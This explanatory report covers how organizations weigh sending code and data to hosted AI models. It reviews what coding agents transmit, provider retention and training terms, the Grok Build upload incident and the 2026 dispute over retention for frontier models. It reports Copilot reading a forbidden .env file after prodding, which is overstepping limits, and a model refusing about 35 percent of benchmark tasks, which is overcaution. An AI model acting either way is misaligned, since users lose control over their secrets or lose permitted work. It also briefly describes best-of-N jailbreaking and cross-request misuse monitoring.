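# How organizations decide what proprietary code and data may reach hosted AI models

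## What leaves an organization when it uses a hosted model

Companies, hospitals, law firms and public bodies use large language models (AI systems that read and write text and code) on material they would not publish, such as source code, design documents and customer records. Most of the strongest models are hosted, meaning they run on computers that a provider or a cloud company controls. Customers reach a hosted model over a network and must send their material to those computers for the model to work on it. An in-house model runs on hardware the organization controls, either on its premises or in its own isolated cloud account. It is usually an open-weight model, meaning that anyone with the hardware can download its trained parameters and run it. Organizations use hosted models, in-house models or both, and must decide which code and data each may receive.

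A prompt is everything a model receives with a request, usually far more than the question someone typed. Providers count it in tokens, fragments of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. Software sends prompts through an API (application programming interface) instead of a chat window. Retention means storing prompts and outputs after the model has answered. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider stores neither, with exceptions. Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, a help page for its coding agent Claude Code, lists two: complying with the law and combating misuse.

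### What a coding tool sends

Autocomplete assistants already sent more than the line under the cursor. In 2024 GitHub listed what its Copilot assistant could gather: the file open for editing, neighbouring or related files, repository addresses and file paths. In chat, it could also gather highlighted code and earlier questions. Coding agents send even more. An agent is a program that lets the model choose actions, such as searching a repository, opening a file or running a command, and returns each result to the model so it can choose the next one. The program runs on the developer's machine but the model is hosted elsewhere, so every result crosses the network.

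Anthropic's *Explore the context window* walks through one bug fix in Claude Code with representative token counts. Before the user types anything, the session holds about 7,850 tokens. About 4,200 of these are Anthropic's instructions to the model. Much of the rest belongs to the customer: a project file with build commands and architecture notes (1,800 tokens), notes the agent kept from earlier sessions (680), and a description of the machine and the state of the repository.

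The user then types a 45-token sentence asking for a fix to a login bug. The agent reads the main authentication file (2,400 tokens), a file it imports (1,100), the middleware (1,800) and the existing tests (1,600). It also searches the codebase for one identifier, which returns 600 tokens of matches. Project rules that match the files it read load automatically and add 670 tokens. The agent explains the fault, edits two files, runs the test suite (1,200 tokens of output) and writes a summary. By then the session holds about 19,700 tokens. The user has pasted no code and has seen little of what the agent read, because the terminal shows only the name of each file read, on a single line.

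Next the user asks for a related fix and tells the agent to have a subagent, a helper with a separate context, do the research. The subagent reads another 6,100 tokens of files, about half of them configuration files, and returns a 420-token summary. As Anthropic points out, this saves room in the main conversation, but the configuration files have still gone to a hosted model.

Total traffic is larger still because each call to the model carries the whole conversation so far, as *FlowPlan* (2026) describes. Caching lowers the price of the repeated text, but the model still processes it. If the agent makes one call per step, the nine calls in the first fix carry a total of roughly 130,000 tokens. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software issues. They found that agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round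 chat about code, and that most of those tokens were input.

That ratio is a poor measure of disclosure because so much of the input is repeated text. The averages in *ContextBench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,136 repair tasks, imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5 read about 430 lines of code per task and OpenAI's GPT-5 about 700, some of them more than once. *RepoMirage* (2026) reports that in successful fixes on a similar benchmark, GPT-5 opened 2.15 files on average and the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 opened 3.97. These figures come from 2025 models working on public repositories, but they are probably the right order of magnitude, which suggests that an ordinary fix discloses a few files. Over some months, a team that makes such fixes every day will send most of the code it is actively working on.

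Some tools send much more at once. The agent in Microsoft's code editor can read the entire workspace of a small project into its context, according to Microsoft's *How Copilot understands your workspace*. Claude Code's web version copies the repository to a virtual machine that Anthropic manages. *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations* (Khojah, Mohamad and Erlenhov, 2026) quotes the chief technology officer of an eye-tracking company as saying that the code editor Cursor indexes "quite a large part" of the codebase. The officer said the company accepts this because it considers its collected data, not its code, the asset to protect.

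Agents also read more than the work requires. *ContextBench* found that 60 to 70 percent of the lines that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieved were outside the code that human experts had marked as necessary. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (Sam-Bodden, 2026) found that compressed code led to as many fixes as whole files, with 19,000 tokens of context per fix instead of 94,000. However, the experiment supplied the location to edit, which an agent in normal use has to search for.

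Credentials leave the same way. Developers often keep passwords and API keys in a file named .env, and an agent may need to read it to diagnose a database fault. In *Impossible to hide secret*, Akhond, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) followed up on a Reddit user's complaint that Copilot had ignored a rule against reading this file. They set up the same restriction and asked Copilot for help with a database connection. After two follow-up prompts, Copilot read the file and tried to change it.

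### Delivery routes, and who can read the content

The table lists the ways an organization can access a model. "Can read" means technically able to read, whether or not the contract permits it.

| Route | Where the model runs | Who can read the content |
|---|---|---|
| Individual plan, which a person buys or gets free | Provider's computers | The provider; the employer usually cannot |
| Business plan, under commercial terms | Provider's computers | The provider; often the employer's administrators too |
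| Direct API | Provider's computers | The provider, and whoever operates the software that makes the calls |
| API through a cloud company | Usually the cloud company's computers | The cloud company; for some services the AI developer |
| Isolated cloud account | Rented machines that the organization administers | The organization; in principle the cloud company, which runs the hardware |
| Open-weight model on own hardware | The organization's machines | The organization, and anyone who breaks in |

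Individual and business plans from the same provider send text to the same company, but the rules on how that company may use it differ. The 2026 version of Anthropic's *Data usage* lets individual users choose whether Anthropic trains on their sessions, and rules out training on commercial customers' code unless they opt in.

Buying through a cloud company can change who receives the text, but buyers can't reliably tell from the product name whether it does. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service for Claude models, the cloud company is the data processor, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Requests through Microsoft Foundry go to Anthropic's own infrastructure. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that, under a rule it introduced in June 2026, Anthropic kept conversations with its Fable 5 model for 30 days on every platform.

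Encryption reduces this exposure less than buyers may expect. It protects text in transit and in storage, and a customer-managed key lets the customer lock the stored copy. But the model can work only on readable text, so whoever runs it handles readable text while it answers. Automated misuse scanning also requires readable text, so a provider may truthfully promise that no employee can see a conversation even though its software scans every word.

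An organization can keep its text entirely away from outsiders only by running the model on its own hardware, and only if no part of the system contacts an outside service. This costs more and means settling for a less capable model. In some designs, a small local model consults a stronger hosted one when it gets stuck. *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code* (2026) points out that the questions it sends may contain private identifiers, file paths or source code.

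### How harm could follow

Storage is the first danger to consider because most of the others depend on it. When a provider retains a prompt, it holds a copy that the customer cannot inspect and may not be able to delete. Copies can also accumulate on the developer's own machine, where Claude Code keeps session transcripts in plain text for 30 days by default.

Human review means the provider's staff read the content, typically after software flags a conversation as possible misuse. The provider decides what counts as misuse, and in 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published its specific criteria.

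Many managers' greatest fear is that providers will train models on their data. The founder of a reading-technology firm told Khojah and colleagues of being afraid "from the start" that chatbots would index and use the firm's proprietary algorithms. A model trained on a prompt could memorize the text and reproduce it for somebody else, even long after the provider has deleted the prompt.

A breach exposes whatever the provider has stored at the time. Data can also leak between customers without a breach. Providers reuse cached work to save computation, and a cache shared between users may reveal something about their queries, according to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026). Separate caches for each user or organization limit this leakage. No benchmark yet measures it on coding platforms, so how much occurs in practice is unknown.

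A legal demand can override a provider's deletion schedule. In 2025, a court in *The New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers, because it had never held their data.

Through onward transfer, content reaches companies the customer did not choose. When Claude Code uses Anthropic's API directly, it sends error logs by default to Sentry, an outside monitoring service. This reporting is off by default when Claude Code runs through Bedrock, Google's Vertex or Foundry. Claude Code's feedback command sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code, and can also open an issue in a public repository. A developer might use the command to report a bug without thinking of it as a disclosure.

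### A training opt-out that did not stop an upload

A vendor's promise not to train on code does not rule out storing it. Grok Build, the coding agent of Elon Musk's company xAI, became a concrete example in July 2026. For *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, an independent researcher, cereblab (2026), recorded the tool's network traffic using test repositories with fake secrets. The tool sent the unredacted contents of a .env file in its conversation with the model and separately uploaded the repository to xAI's cloud storage. On a 12 GB repository that the model never read, the conversation came to 192 KB, and the upload had reached 5.10 GiB when cereblab stopped recording. In another run, cereblab told the agent to open no files, then rebuilt the repository from the captured upload. The rebuilt copy contained a planted file that the agent had not opened and the full history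 of changes, which can include passwords that developers deleted years earlier.

The "Improve the model" setting was off during that run. It controlled training and had no effect on the upload, so xAI could have kept its word on training while holding a complete copy of the code. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* reports that xAI neither asked developers for permission nor notified them. Willison (2026) relayed an account from one user who had started the tool in a home directory and reported watching it upload SSH keys (login credentials for other machines), a password manager's database, documents, photos and videos.

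On July 13 xAI disabled the uploads with a server-side change that left the installed program as it was, and Musk promised to delete everything already uploaded. The company said that it never stores code from enterprise teams with zero data retention (ZDR), and it pointed individual users to a privacy command. cereblab tested that command and found that it controls retention but does not stop the tool from sending data. By contrast, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex sent only the files they opened, not a copy of the repository, in the same researcher's comparison, The Hacker News (2026) reported.

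### Kinds of evidence

A traffic recording like cereblab's proves that code left the machine and that xAI's servers accepted it. It cannot show who read the code afterwards or whether xAI trained on it, and cereblab lists training as unproven. Provider terms and documentation show what a company promised on a given date, but outsiders can seldom check whether it kept those promises.

User reports can reveal kinds of failure but not how often they occur, because people post when something goes wrong. Akhond and colleagues catalogued 32 distinct security and privacy issues from 446 Reddit posts, which they selected from 1.1 million. Interviews can explain why a company chose its rules. Khojah and colleagues interviewed 11 managers, most of them in Sweden, which is too few to show how common any rule is. Surveys reach more people, though they depend on what employees will admit. Monitoring software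 records behaviour directly, but only at organizations that installed it. Court records can include facts that a provider disclosed only because it was compelled to, but few disputes get that far.

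## What provider terms promise about storage, review and training

A provider makes its promises in several documents that carry different weight. The contract and its data processing addendum bind the provider. Help articles and technical documentation contain most of the practical detail, such as how many days a batch job stays on disk, but the provider can edit them at any time. Unless another date is given, the terms described here are those that were online in early December 2026.

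### Training

The large providers make business customers nearly the same promise not to train on their data without permission. OpenAI states that since March 1, 2023 it has not used data sent to its API to train or improve models, unless the customer opts in. Its 2025 OpenAI services agreement similarly limits its use of customer content to providing the service, obeying the law, enforcing its policies and preventing abuse. Anthropic promises never to train on retained API data without express permission. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* rules out training without the customer's "prior permission or instruction", for both preview and finished models. Microsoft makes the same promise for the OpenAI models it sells, and adds that OpenAI cannot see or use the data.

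An organization can give a provider permission to train on its data in ways that a manager might not notice. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* lists feedback in the Playground, a web page for trying out models, as one way API customers opt in. An administrator can opt in a whole organization through Anthropic's Development Partner Program, though only for material sent directly to Anthropic's own API. Individual plans follow different rules, and OpenAI trains on data from them by default.

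Providers make such similar promises to business customers about training that customers can rarely use them to choose between providers. The rules on storage and human review differ much more.

### OpenAI: monitoring logs and application state

OpenAI may store API content in abuse-monitoring logs and as application state. It uses the logs to look for misuse, and they can contain prompts, responses and the scores that automatic classifiers gave them. Application state is the data a feature must store to work, such as an uploaded file or the history of a conversation that the customer wants to resume. Each has its own rules, so OpenAI may still store application state for a customer who has switched off the logs.

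By default, OpenAI keeps the logs for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it considers this reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party from harm.

Whether the provider stores application state depends on the endpoint (the address through which software calls one function of the API), even for the same code sent to the same model. The chat completions endpoint stores none for ordinary text. The newer Responses endpoint stores response data for at least 30 days unless the developer sets the "store" parameter to false.

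OpenAI offers two exemptions from logging, and a customer needs its approval for either:

- **Modified Abuse Monitoring** keeps customer content out of the abuse logs, apart from rare cases involving images and files. Every feature keeps working, including those that store data.
- **ZDR** does the same and also treats "store" as false, even when a request sets it to true.

Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) can still call endpoints that OpenAI lists as ineligible for it, and those endpoints may store application state as usual. An administrator can also set the controls for each project, including switching them off, so a company with ZDR may have one team whose prompts OpenAI logs in the normal way.

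On August 19, 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* stated that OpenAI personnel cannot review the content of customers with Zero Data Retention (ZDR). According to OpenAI's documentation, however, the company may keep an encrypted cache of numbers computed from a prompt on the machine that processed it, for up to 24 hours. Whatever arrangement a customer has, OpenAI scans submitted images and files for child sexual abuse material and retains suspected images for manual review. It also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from a specific customer for specific models, after written notice. Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed in August, is meant to let software monitor for misuse across many requests without ending ZDR.

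### Anthropic: an unclear default and a narrow exemption

Anthropic's default for storing API content is unclear because its documents describe it differently. Its developer documentation says that it does not retain conversation content by default, except for Covered Models, its name for the highly capable models, including Fable 5, that fall under its June 2026 retention rule. But *How long do you store my organization’s data?* promises automatic deletion within 30 days, which implies that some content is stored. For Claude Code on commercial accounts, Anthropic gives 30 days as the standard retention period.

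The statements could all be true, since text deleted within a minute has also been deleted within 30 days. However, when a zero data retention (ZDR) customer turns retention back on for one workspace, the option to select is "Standard data retention (30-day retention)", so 30 days is the safer assumption.

Anthropic's sales team has to enable ZDR for each organization separately, so a subsidiary that opens its own account starts without it. Coverage also depends on the product:

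| Anthropic product | Does ZDR cover it? |
|---|---|
| Main Messages API, with eligible features | Yes |
| Claude Code using a commercial API key | Yes |
| Claude Code on an Enterprise plan | Only through a separate ZDR offering |
| Chat on Team and Enterprise plans | No |
| Claude Console, including its testing playground | No |
| Claude for Excel | No |
| Managed Agents, which run on Anthropic's side | No; transcripts stay until the customer deletes them |
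| Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans | No |

A company can have a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement for its software while Anthropic stores everything its staff type into the chat window. Storage can also last much longer than 30 days when the employer wants records. Anthropic's Compliance API gives organizations access to records of their users' activity, including transcripts of local Claude Code sessions, which are kept for six years by default. The API does not capture local sessions under ZDR.

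Some storage continues under every arrangement. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for ZDR customers. If its automated systems flag a session, it may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years, and under its commercial retention policy it keeps the classifier scores for up to seven. Because flagging is automatic, a false alarm can have the same effect as a real violation. This probably matters more to a security team that handles attack code than to a team that writes payroll software. Anthropic also keeps data attached to user feedback for five years.

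### Google and Microsoft

At Google, customers largely have to set up zero data retention themselves. Google Cloud caches inputs and outputs for its Gemini models for up to 24 hours by default. Some models also write data derived from the prompt to disk when memory runs out, and customers who cannot accept this must turn off that part of the cache. The Interactions API saves conversations by default, so customers must also set "store" to false there.

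Customers do not have this choice with some features. When a model uses Google Search, Google keeps logs of queries derived from the prompt for up to three days. When a model uses Google Maps, Google stores prompts and outputs for 30 days. CodeMender, Google's agent for finding and fixing faults in code, stores encrypted snippets of source code for up to seven days while a scan is running.

Google Cloud's abuse monitoring depends on the customer's contract. Under the standard online terms, it may log prompts that its classifiers flag as suspicious, keep them for up to 90 days and let authorized employees review them. Customers with a negotiated Master Agreement are exempt by default. The retention period is three times OpenAI's, but OpenAI's default logging covers ordinary use as well as suspicious prompts.

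Google also uses the term ZDR more loosely than OpenAI or Anthropic. For one restricted model, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), it may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days. Google considers this consistent with ZDR for Master Agreement customers because the logs are stored in the customer's own cloud environment and Google has no right to have people review them. This may be acceptable, but a buyer who sees only the term "ZDR" would expect no logs.

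Under Microsoft's terms for OpenAI models on Azure, last updated on October 3, 2025, software that includes other language models reviews prompts and outputs without storing them. If it finds signs of abuse, it may select a sample for human review, and Microsoft stores that sample. The reviewers are Microsoft employees who need a manager's approval for access. Those who review data from deployments in the European Economic Area must be located there.

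Eligible customers can apply to Microsoft for modified abuse monitoring, which ends the storage and the human review. Automated review may continue. If it finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may restrict the account or ask the customer to accept human review again. In a 2025 version of its terms, Microsoft warned that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers.

### Who handles the data when a cloud company sells the model

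In European data-protection law, a data processor is a company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf and under its instructions. The customer needs a contract with that company, so its lawyers have to know which one it is. For Anthropic's models the answer varies even within one cloud, according to Anthropic:

| What the customer buys | Data processor |
|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon Web Services (AWS) |
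| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic |

Unlike Claude on Azure, OpenAI's models on Azure are hosted by Microsoft, under Microsoft's data protection addendum, and do not interact with OpenAI's services.

According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Claude in Foundry can now run on either Anthropic's infrastructure or Azure's, and Anthropic operates both deployments. In the Azure version, Anthropic keeps retained and flagged content on Azure but sends classifier scores, identifiers and billing data to its own systems. The most capable Claude models, Fable and Mythos, are available only on Anthropic's infrastructure.

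Prompt storage also depends on which company sells access to a model, even when the developer is the same. OpenAI's own API keeps logs of ordinary text requests for up to 30 days by default. For OpenAI's proprietary models, AWS stores only traffic that a classifier has flagged, also for up to 30 days, according to the European edition of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Google Cloud logs every prompt and response for OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models for up to 30 days, unless the customer obtains an exemption. An organization that approves "GPT" without naming the seller therefore leaves open how much of its code will be stored.

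Bedrock gives customers the most direct control. According to AWS's *Data retention*, a customer can set an account or project to "none", which makes Bedrock refuse any request to a model that requires retention. An administrator can impose that setting on the whole organization. But the setting applies only in the AWS region where the customer made it, and other regions use each model's default. Setting "store" to false is weaker than choosing "none", because AWS may still keep the data for safety review in a form the customer cannot retrieve.

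Two companies sometimes describe the same service differently. Anthropic states that data retained for Covered Models on the Google-managed service stays within Google's cloud, but Google's terms require customers to enable sharing with Anthropic before using Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. One text may be out of date, but a customer cannot tell which without asking.

### Where providers store and process data

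Data residency is a provider's promise to store data in a particular country or region, which is separate from a promise to process it there. OpenAI lets eligible API customers store content in ten regions: the United States, Europe, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Japan, India, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. It runs models in the customer's chosen region only if that region is the United States, Europe or, for a few models, the United Arab Emirates. If a customer picks Japan, OpenAI stores the content there but may process prompts elsewhere.

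Customers must get OpenAI's approval for an abuse-monitoring control and sign a contract amendment to use any region outside the United States. Regional endpoints cost 10 percent more for eligible models released on or after March 5, 2026. OpenAI's regional data promise does not cover account details, usage statistics or other data that contains no customer content.

Microsoft stores data in the geography the customer chose for every deployment type. A "Global" deployment may process prompts wherever Microsoft runs the model, while a "DataZone" deployment keeps processing within the United States or within the European Union. On Google Cloud, cached data stays in the chosen region if the customer uses a regional endpoint, but a request to the global endpoint can go to any region. When AWS routes a Bedrock request to another region for processing, it keeps any data it must retain in that other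 region.

As of December, Claude in Foundry had a US zone but no European one. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that this gap was already affecting decisions. It quoted a consultant on Reddit who said that a client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Anthropic models through Foundry. This is a single anonymous account, but the lack of a European zone is a plausible reason for a European bank to refuse.

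### How a ZDR customer steps outside the arrangement

ZDR applies to a request only if every feature involved can work without storage, which rules out several useful ones. Batch processing lets a customer submit many requests at once and collect the answers later, so the provider has to store the data in the meantime. Anthropic keeps batch data for 29 days. It keeps files uploaded through its Files API until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer has set. Hosted code execution lets the model run programs in a container on Anthropic's computers, and Anthropic can keep the container's data for up to 30 days.

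Anthropic lets ZDR customers use these features, but describes doing so as a choice to "step outside your ZDR arrangement for that specific data". The rest of the organization's traffic remains under ZDR. The person making this choice may be a programmer who found the feature in the documentation and has never seen the agreement.

When an organization has enabled the settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, Anthropic's API rejects most requests that use an ineligible feature and returns an error naming it. Anthropic could do the same for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), but they get no such error, so they have to block ineligible features themselves or rely on training their developers to avoid them.

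A feature's eligibility for zero data retention (ZDR) depends mostly on where its data is stored. Anthropic's memory tool is eligible even though it lets a model keep notes between sessions, because the customer stores the notes. Its computer-use tool is also eligible, because the customer's own environment captures and stores the screenshots.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to link a model to outside tools such as ticket systems and databases. OpenAI warns that data sent to a remote MCP server falls under the retention policy of whoever runs the server. Anthropic likewise excludes third-party integrations from zero data retention (ZDR).

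### One source file, four routes

Suppose a developer wants help with the authentication file from the login-bug example and can send it to OpenAI in four ways. The table assumes that no classifier flags the file and no court intervenes.

| Route | How long OpenAI stores it | Who at OpenAI may read it | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual ChatGPT plan, default settings | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Authorized staff and contractors, for abuse, support, legal matters or model improvement | Yes, unless the user opts out |
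| API, default settings, Responses endpoint | Up to 30 days in the abuse log; at least 30 days as application state | Staff, for purposes the contract allows | No, unless the customer opts in |
| API with ZDR | Not after the answer, except an encrypted cache for up to 24 hours | Nobody | No, unless the customer opts in |
| API with ZDR, sent as a batch job | Until the customer deletes it | Not stated for stored batch data | No, unless the customer opts in |

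The details for individual plans come from OpenAI's consumer help pages, which also advise users not to enter sensitive information they would not want someone to review. OpenAI is less explicit about who can read ordinary API logs. It presents having no staff review as a benefit of zero data retention (ZDR), which implies that staff can review content when ZDR is not in place.

Even when a customer has zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI may keep a batch job's file longer than it would have kept the default logs, because the file stays until someone deletes it. Customers can avoid this by setting an expiry date on uploaded files.

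Anthropic would handle the same file differently. On an individual plan, it keeps Claude Code sessions for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not. By default, the API deletes the file within 30 days, while zero data retention (ZDR) leaves no stored copy. However, a batch job under ZDR lasts 29 days before it expires automatically. If a classifier flagged the file, Anthropic could keep it for up to two years, even under ZDR.

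An individual user who has opted out of training gets about the same storage period from Anthropic as a company on standard commercial terms. The main difference is that an employee can change the training setting on a personal account at any time, and the employer cannot control it.

### Whether providers keep their terms, and whether the terms last

A customer can check that a setting is on. Anthropic shows the retention period in a customer's privacy settings. On Azure, once Microsoft has approved a customer to turn off storage for abuse monitoring, the resource's settings show "ContentLogging" as "false". These settings show what the provider has recorded about the account, but the customer cannot inspect the provider's storage to confirm them. An outsider could detect xAI's uploads because they crossed the developer's own network, but deletion, staff access and training happen on the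 provider's systems, where customers cannot observe them. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists audits and certifications, which offer indirect evidence.

Nearly all these terms allow a provider to retain data longer than promised to meet a legal obligation, such as the 2025 preservation order in the *New York Times* case. OpenAI told customers at the time that the order did not change its training policies.

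Terms can also change after a customer has approved a service. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, prevail over the customer's agreement if the two conflict, so a company that reviewed only its main agreement also needs to monitor the service terms. Some changes favour customers. When Claude Fable 5 was new on Bedrock in 2026, AWS required customers to choose a setting that instructed AWS to retain their data and share it with the model's developer. By December, AWS had replaced that arrangement with review by its own staff and stated that it did not share content with developers.

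Other changes are easy to miss. In February 2025 a customer on Microsoft's support forum, Simon (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, noticed that the Azure OpenAI privacy terms no longer included a sentence saying that Microsoft stored all prompts and generated content for up to 30 days. Simon could not find the period on any related page and asked whether it still applied. He could establish the earlier wording only because the Web Archive had saved a copy in September 2024. Microsoft's change log has two entries between that copy and Simon's post, for November and December 2024. They mention a new automated review, new processing locations and a new storage feature, but not the missing sentence.

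## The 2026 dispute over mandatory retention for the most capable models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and required any organization using them to accept 30 days of retention, even if its agreement provided for zero data retention (ZDR). Customers seldom react publicly when a provider changes its terms, but some refused the new model within days, and by September Anthropic had announced an alternative.

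### The rule and the reason for it

Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models that fall under the rule. A Claude model qualifies when its abilities, for example in software engineering or cybersecurity, go well beyond those of earlier models and would make misuse more dangerous. By November 9 the list included six models: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is on general sale, while Mythos is available only to approved partners. The rule applies on every platform, including those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

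According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, only organizations with ZDR had to change anything to use Fable. On Anthropic's own API, they had to turn on retention for a workspace, which is a subdivision of an account. Their other workspaces kept ZDR. Because the setting applies to the whole workspace, Anthropic presumably also stores requests made there to older Claude models. On Microsoft's Azure, they needed a separate subscription. A company that wants Fable for some projects and ZDR for others therefore has to separate them before anyone starts work.

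Anthropic and GitHub have stated the retention period inconsistently. In its list of Covered Models, Anthropic promises deletion after "at least 30 days", but its page on retention practices gives 30 days, and GitHub told its customers "up to 30 days". The difference between a minimum and a maximum would matter legally.

Anthropic adopted the rule because some misuse shows only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Espionage and extortion campaigns can consist of steps that each look like normal technical work. OpenAI agrees about the problem. At a press briefing quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in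 one conversation, and in another asks about remote access or what security tools can detect.

Customers have their own reason to want this kind of monitoring, because a thief with a stolen API key can send requests that look ordinary individually. According to the security blog ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic's August risk report describes attackers who used a compromised account or key against the customer's own systems, data or staff. Anthropic caught several of them only by looking at multiple requests together.

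To make the rule more acceptable, Anthropic limited who could read the stored text. By default, none of its staff can. When its software flags a conversation as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic gives flagging only as an example of what can trigger human review, so there may be other triggers. Eligible organizations can add customer-managed keys and receive their own record of access. In July, Anthropic also referred readers to a technical white paper on the threats to retained data and the controls against them, but by November it had removed both references to it from the page.

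### Whether data retained through Bedrock leaves AWS

Anthropic states on both its July and November pages that data retained through Amazon Bedrock "stays in AWS". This appears to conflict with AWS's initial requirement for Fable 5 that data be shared with developers.

The statements are consistent if "stays" refers only to location, since Anthropic can have access to text stored on Amazon's machines. By December AWS had ended the sharing, so, going by its wording, retained prompts no longer reached Anthropic. In June a Bedrock customer had much less reason to believe that retained prompts did not reach Anthropic. A security team that approved "Fable through Bedrock" at launch and has not reviewed that decision since is relying on an approval for a different arrangement.

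### How customers responded

Microsoft reacted almost at once. On June 10, Reuters, citing a Verge report based on unnamed sources, wrote that Microsoft was limiting employees' use of Fable 5 while its legal teams studied the retention requirement. The worry was about customer data and confidential information. According to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*, material flagged by Anthropic's safety systems could become visible to a rival company during an investigation.

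Microsoft was selling the same model to others. On June 9 its subsidiary GitHub had made Fable 5 available in Copilot, but turned it off by default for business and enterprise plans (GitHub, 2026). Administrators who enabled it acknowledged that Anthropic would retain prompts and outputs. GitHub's other Claude models stayed under ZDR. Microsoft let each customer decide whether to accept the retention term and, as a customer itself, decided to wait, so its conduct was less hypocritical than it seems.

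Because Fable 5 was suspended on June 12, it is impossible to tell how long Microsoft would otherwise have kept its restriction. Retention was the stated reason for the restriction, but the company was already reducing its staff's use of Claude. It was ending employees' Claude Code licences on June 30, a decision Windows Central describes as not directly related.

The ARC Prize Foundation's refusal is easier to interpret. Its ARC-AGI abstract reasoning tests are useful only if models have never seen the questions. Testing a hosted model requires sending private questions to the provider, so the foundation insists on a ZDR agreement with every provider it tests. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 and said it would publish those results if it could test without handing the questions over. Anthropic had promised not to train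 on retained data, but a leak of the stored questions would still spoil them for every later model.

Other evaluators published scores for Fable 5, including Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, which uses some proprietary benchmarks. ARC Prize refused, perhaps because an existing rule kept it from quietly making an exception.

Regulated firms objected on more practical grounds, which Anthropic later set out in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A bank that lets a new company hold its data may have to notify its clients, amend contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. Some firms also have to control who sees privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Their own reviewers, unlike Anthropic's, are trained and cleared for that material. The GDPR, Europe's data-protection law, allows a processor to store personal data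 if there is a lawful basis and a suitable contract. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore goes too far in attributing the firms' absence to storage that would violate the GDPR. Establishing the legal basis and contract is a more plausible obstacle than an outright ban.

The June text of Anthropic's notice included endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe. In September Stripe also endorsed the replacement, which it said would let it use the covered models while keeping conversation logs in its own AWS environment. Stripe's two endorsements are consistent, because a security chief can approve of a provider's monitoring policy and still prefer that the provider not hold the logs.

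The number of organizations that avoided Fable 5 because of retention is unknown. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use the model, but gives no number. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, mostly large ones with an interest in the outcome. It acknowledged feedback about price and safeguards at the same time, so retention was not the only complaint. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5's safeguards led to refusals on about 35 percent of the tasks. Those refusals could have given a company good reason to use something else, even if it had no objection to 30 days of storage.

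### From the risk report to the alternatives

In its August risk report, as quoted by Axios, Anthropic said the rule was probably "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also saw a real risk to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", but considered retention essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests. Microsoft and ARC Prize had already responded to the rule two months before the report.

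On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it presented as a way to keep offering ZDR. Without naming Anthropic, OpenAI said that customers had to let the provider retain sensitive content to use some recent models, and that many organizations could not reconcile this with their obligations. The next day, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic planned to soften its rule. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1.

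OpenAI's preview may have hastened that announcement, but the design was already under way. Anthropic had spent months on it with security officers from eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the largest US banks, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Individual customers without that influence had to wait for the result.

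### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI already ran automated checks on ZDR traffic, but they judged each interaction separately. Private Safety Processing adds a memory that OpenAI's staff are not supposed to be able to read. In the version for ZDR customers, the process runs as follows:

1. A request arrives through the API, and the existing checks examine it.
2. The content remains, encrypted, in storage that the customer controls.
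3. Automated systems compare related interactions, looking for example for repeated attempts to get past safeguards, coordination between accounts, or an agent that carries on after a user has told it to stop.
4. If they find a risk, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, with no prompt or output.
5. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to take action. The customer can investigate in its own records, and can choose to send OpenAI some of the content if it wants to appeal.

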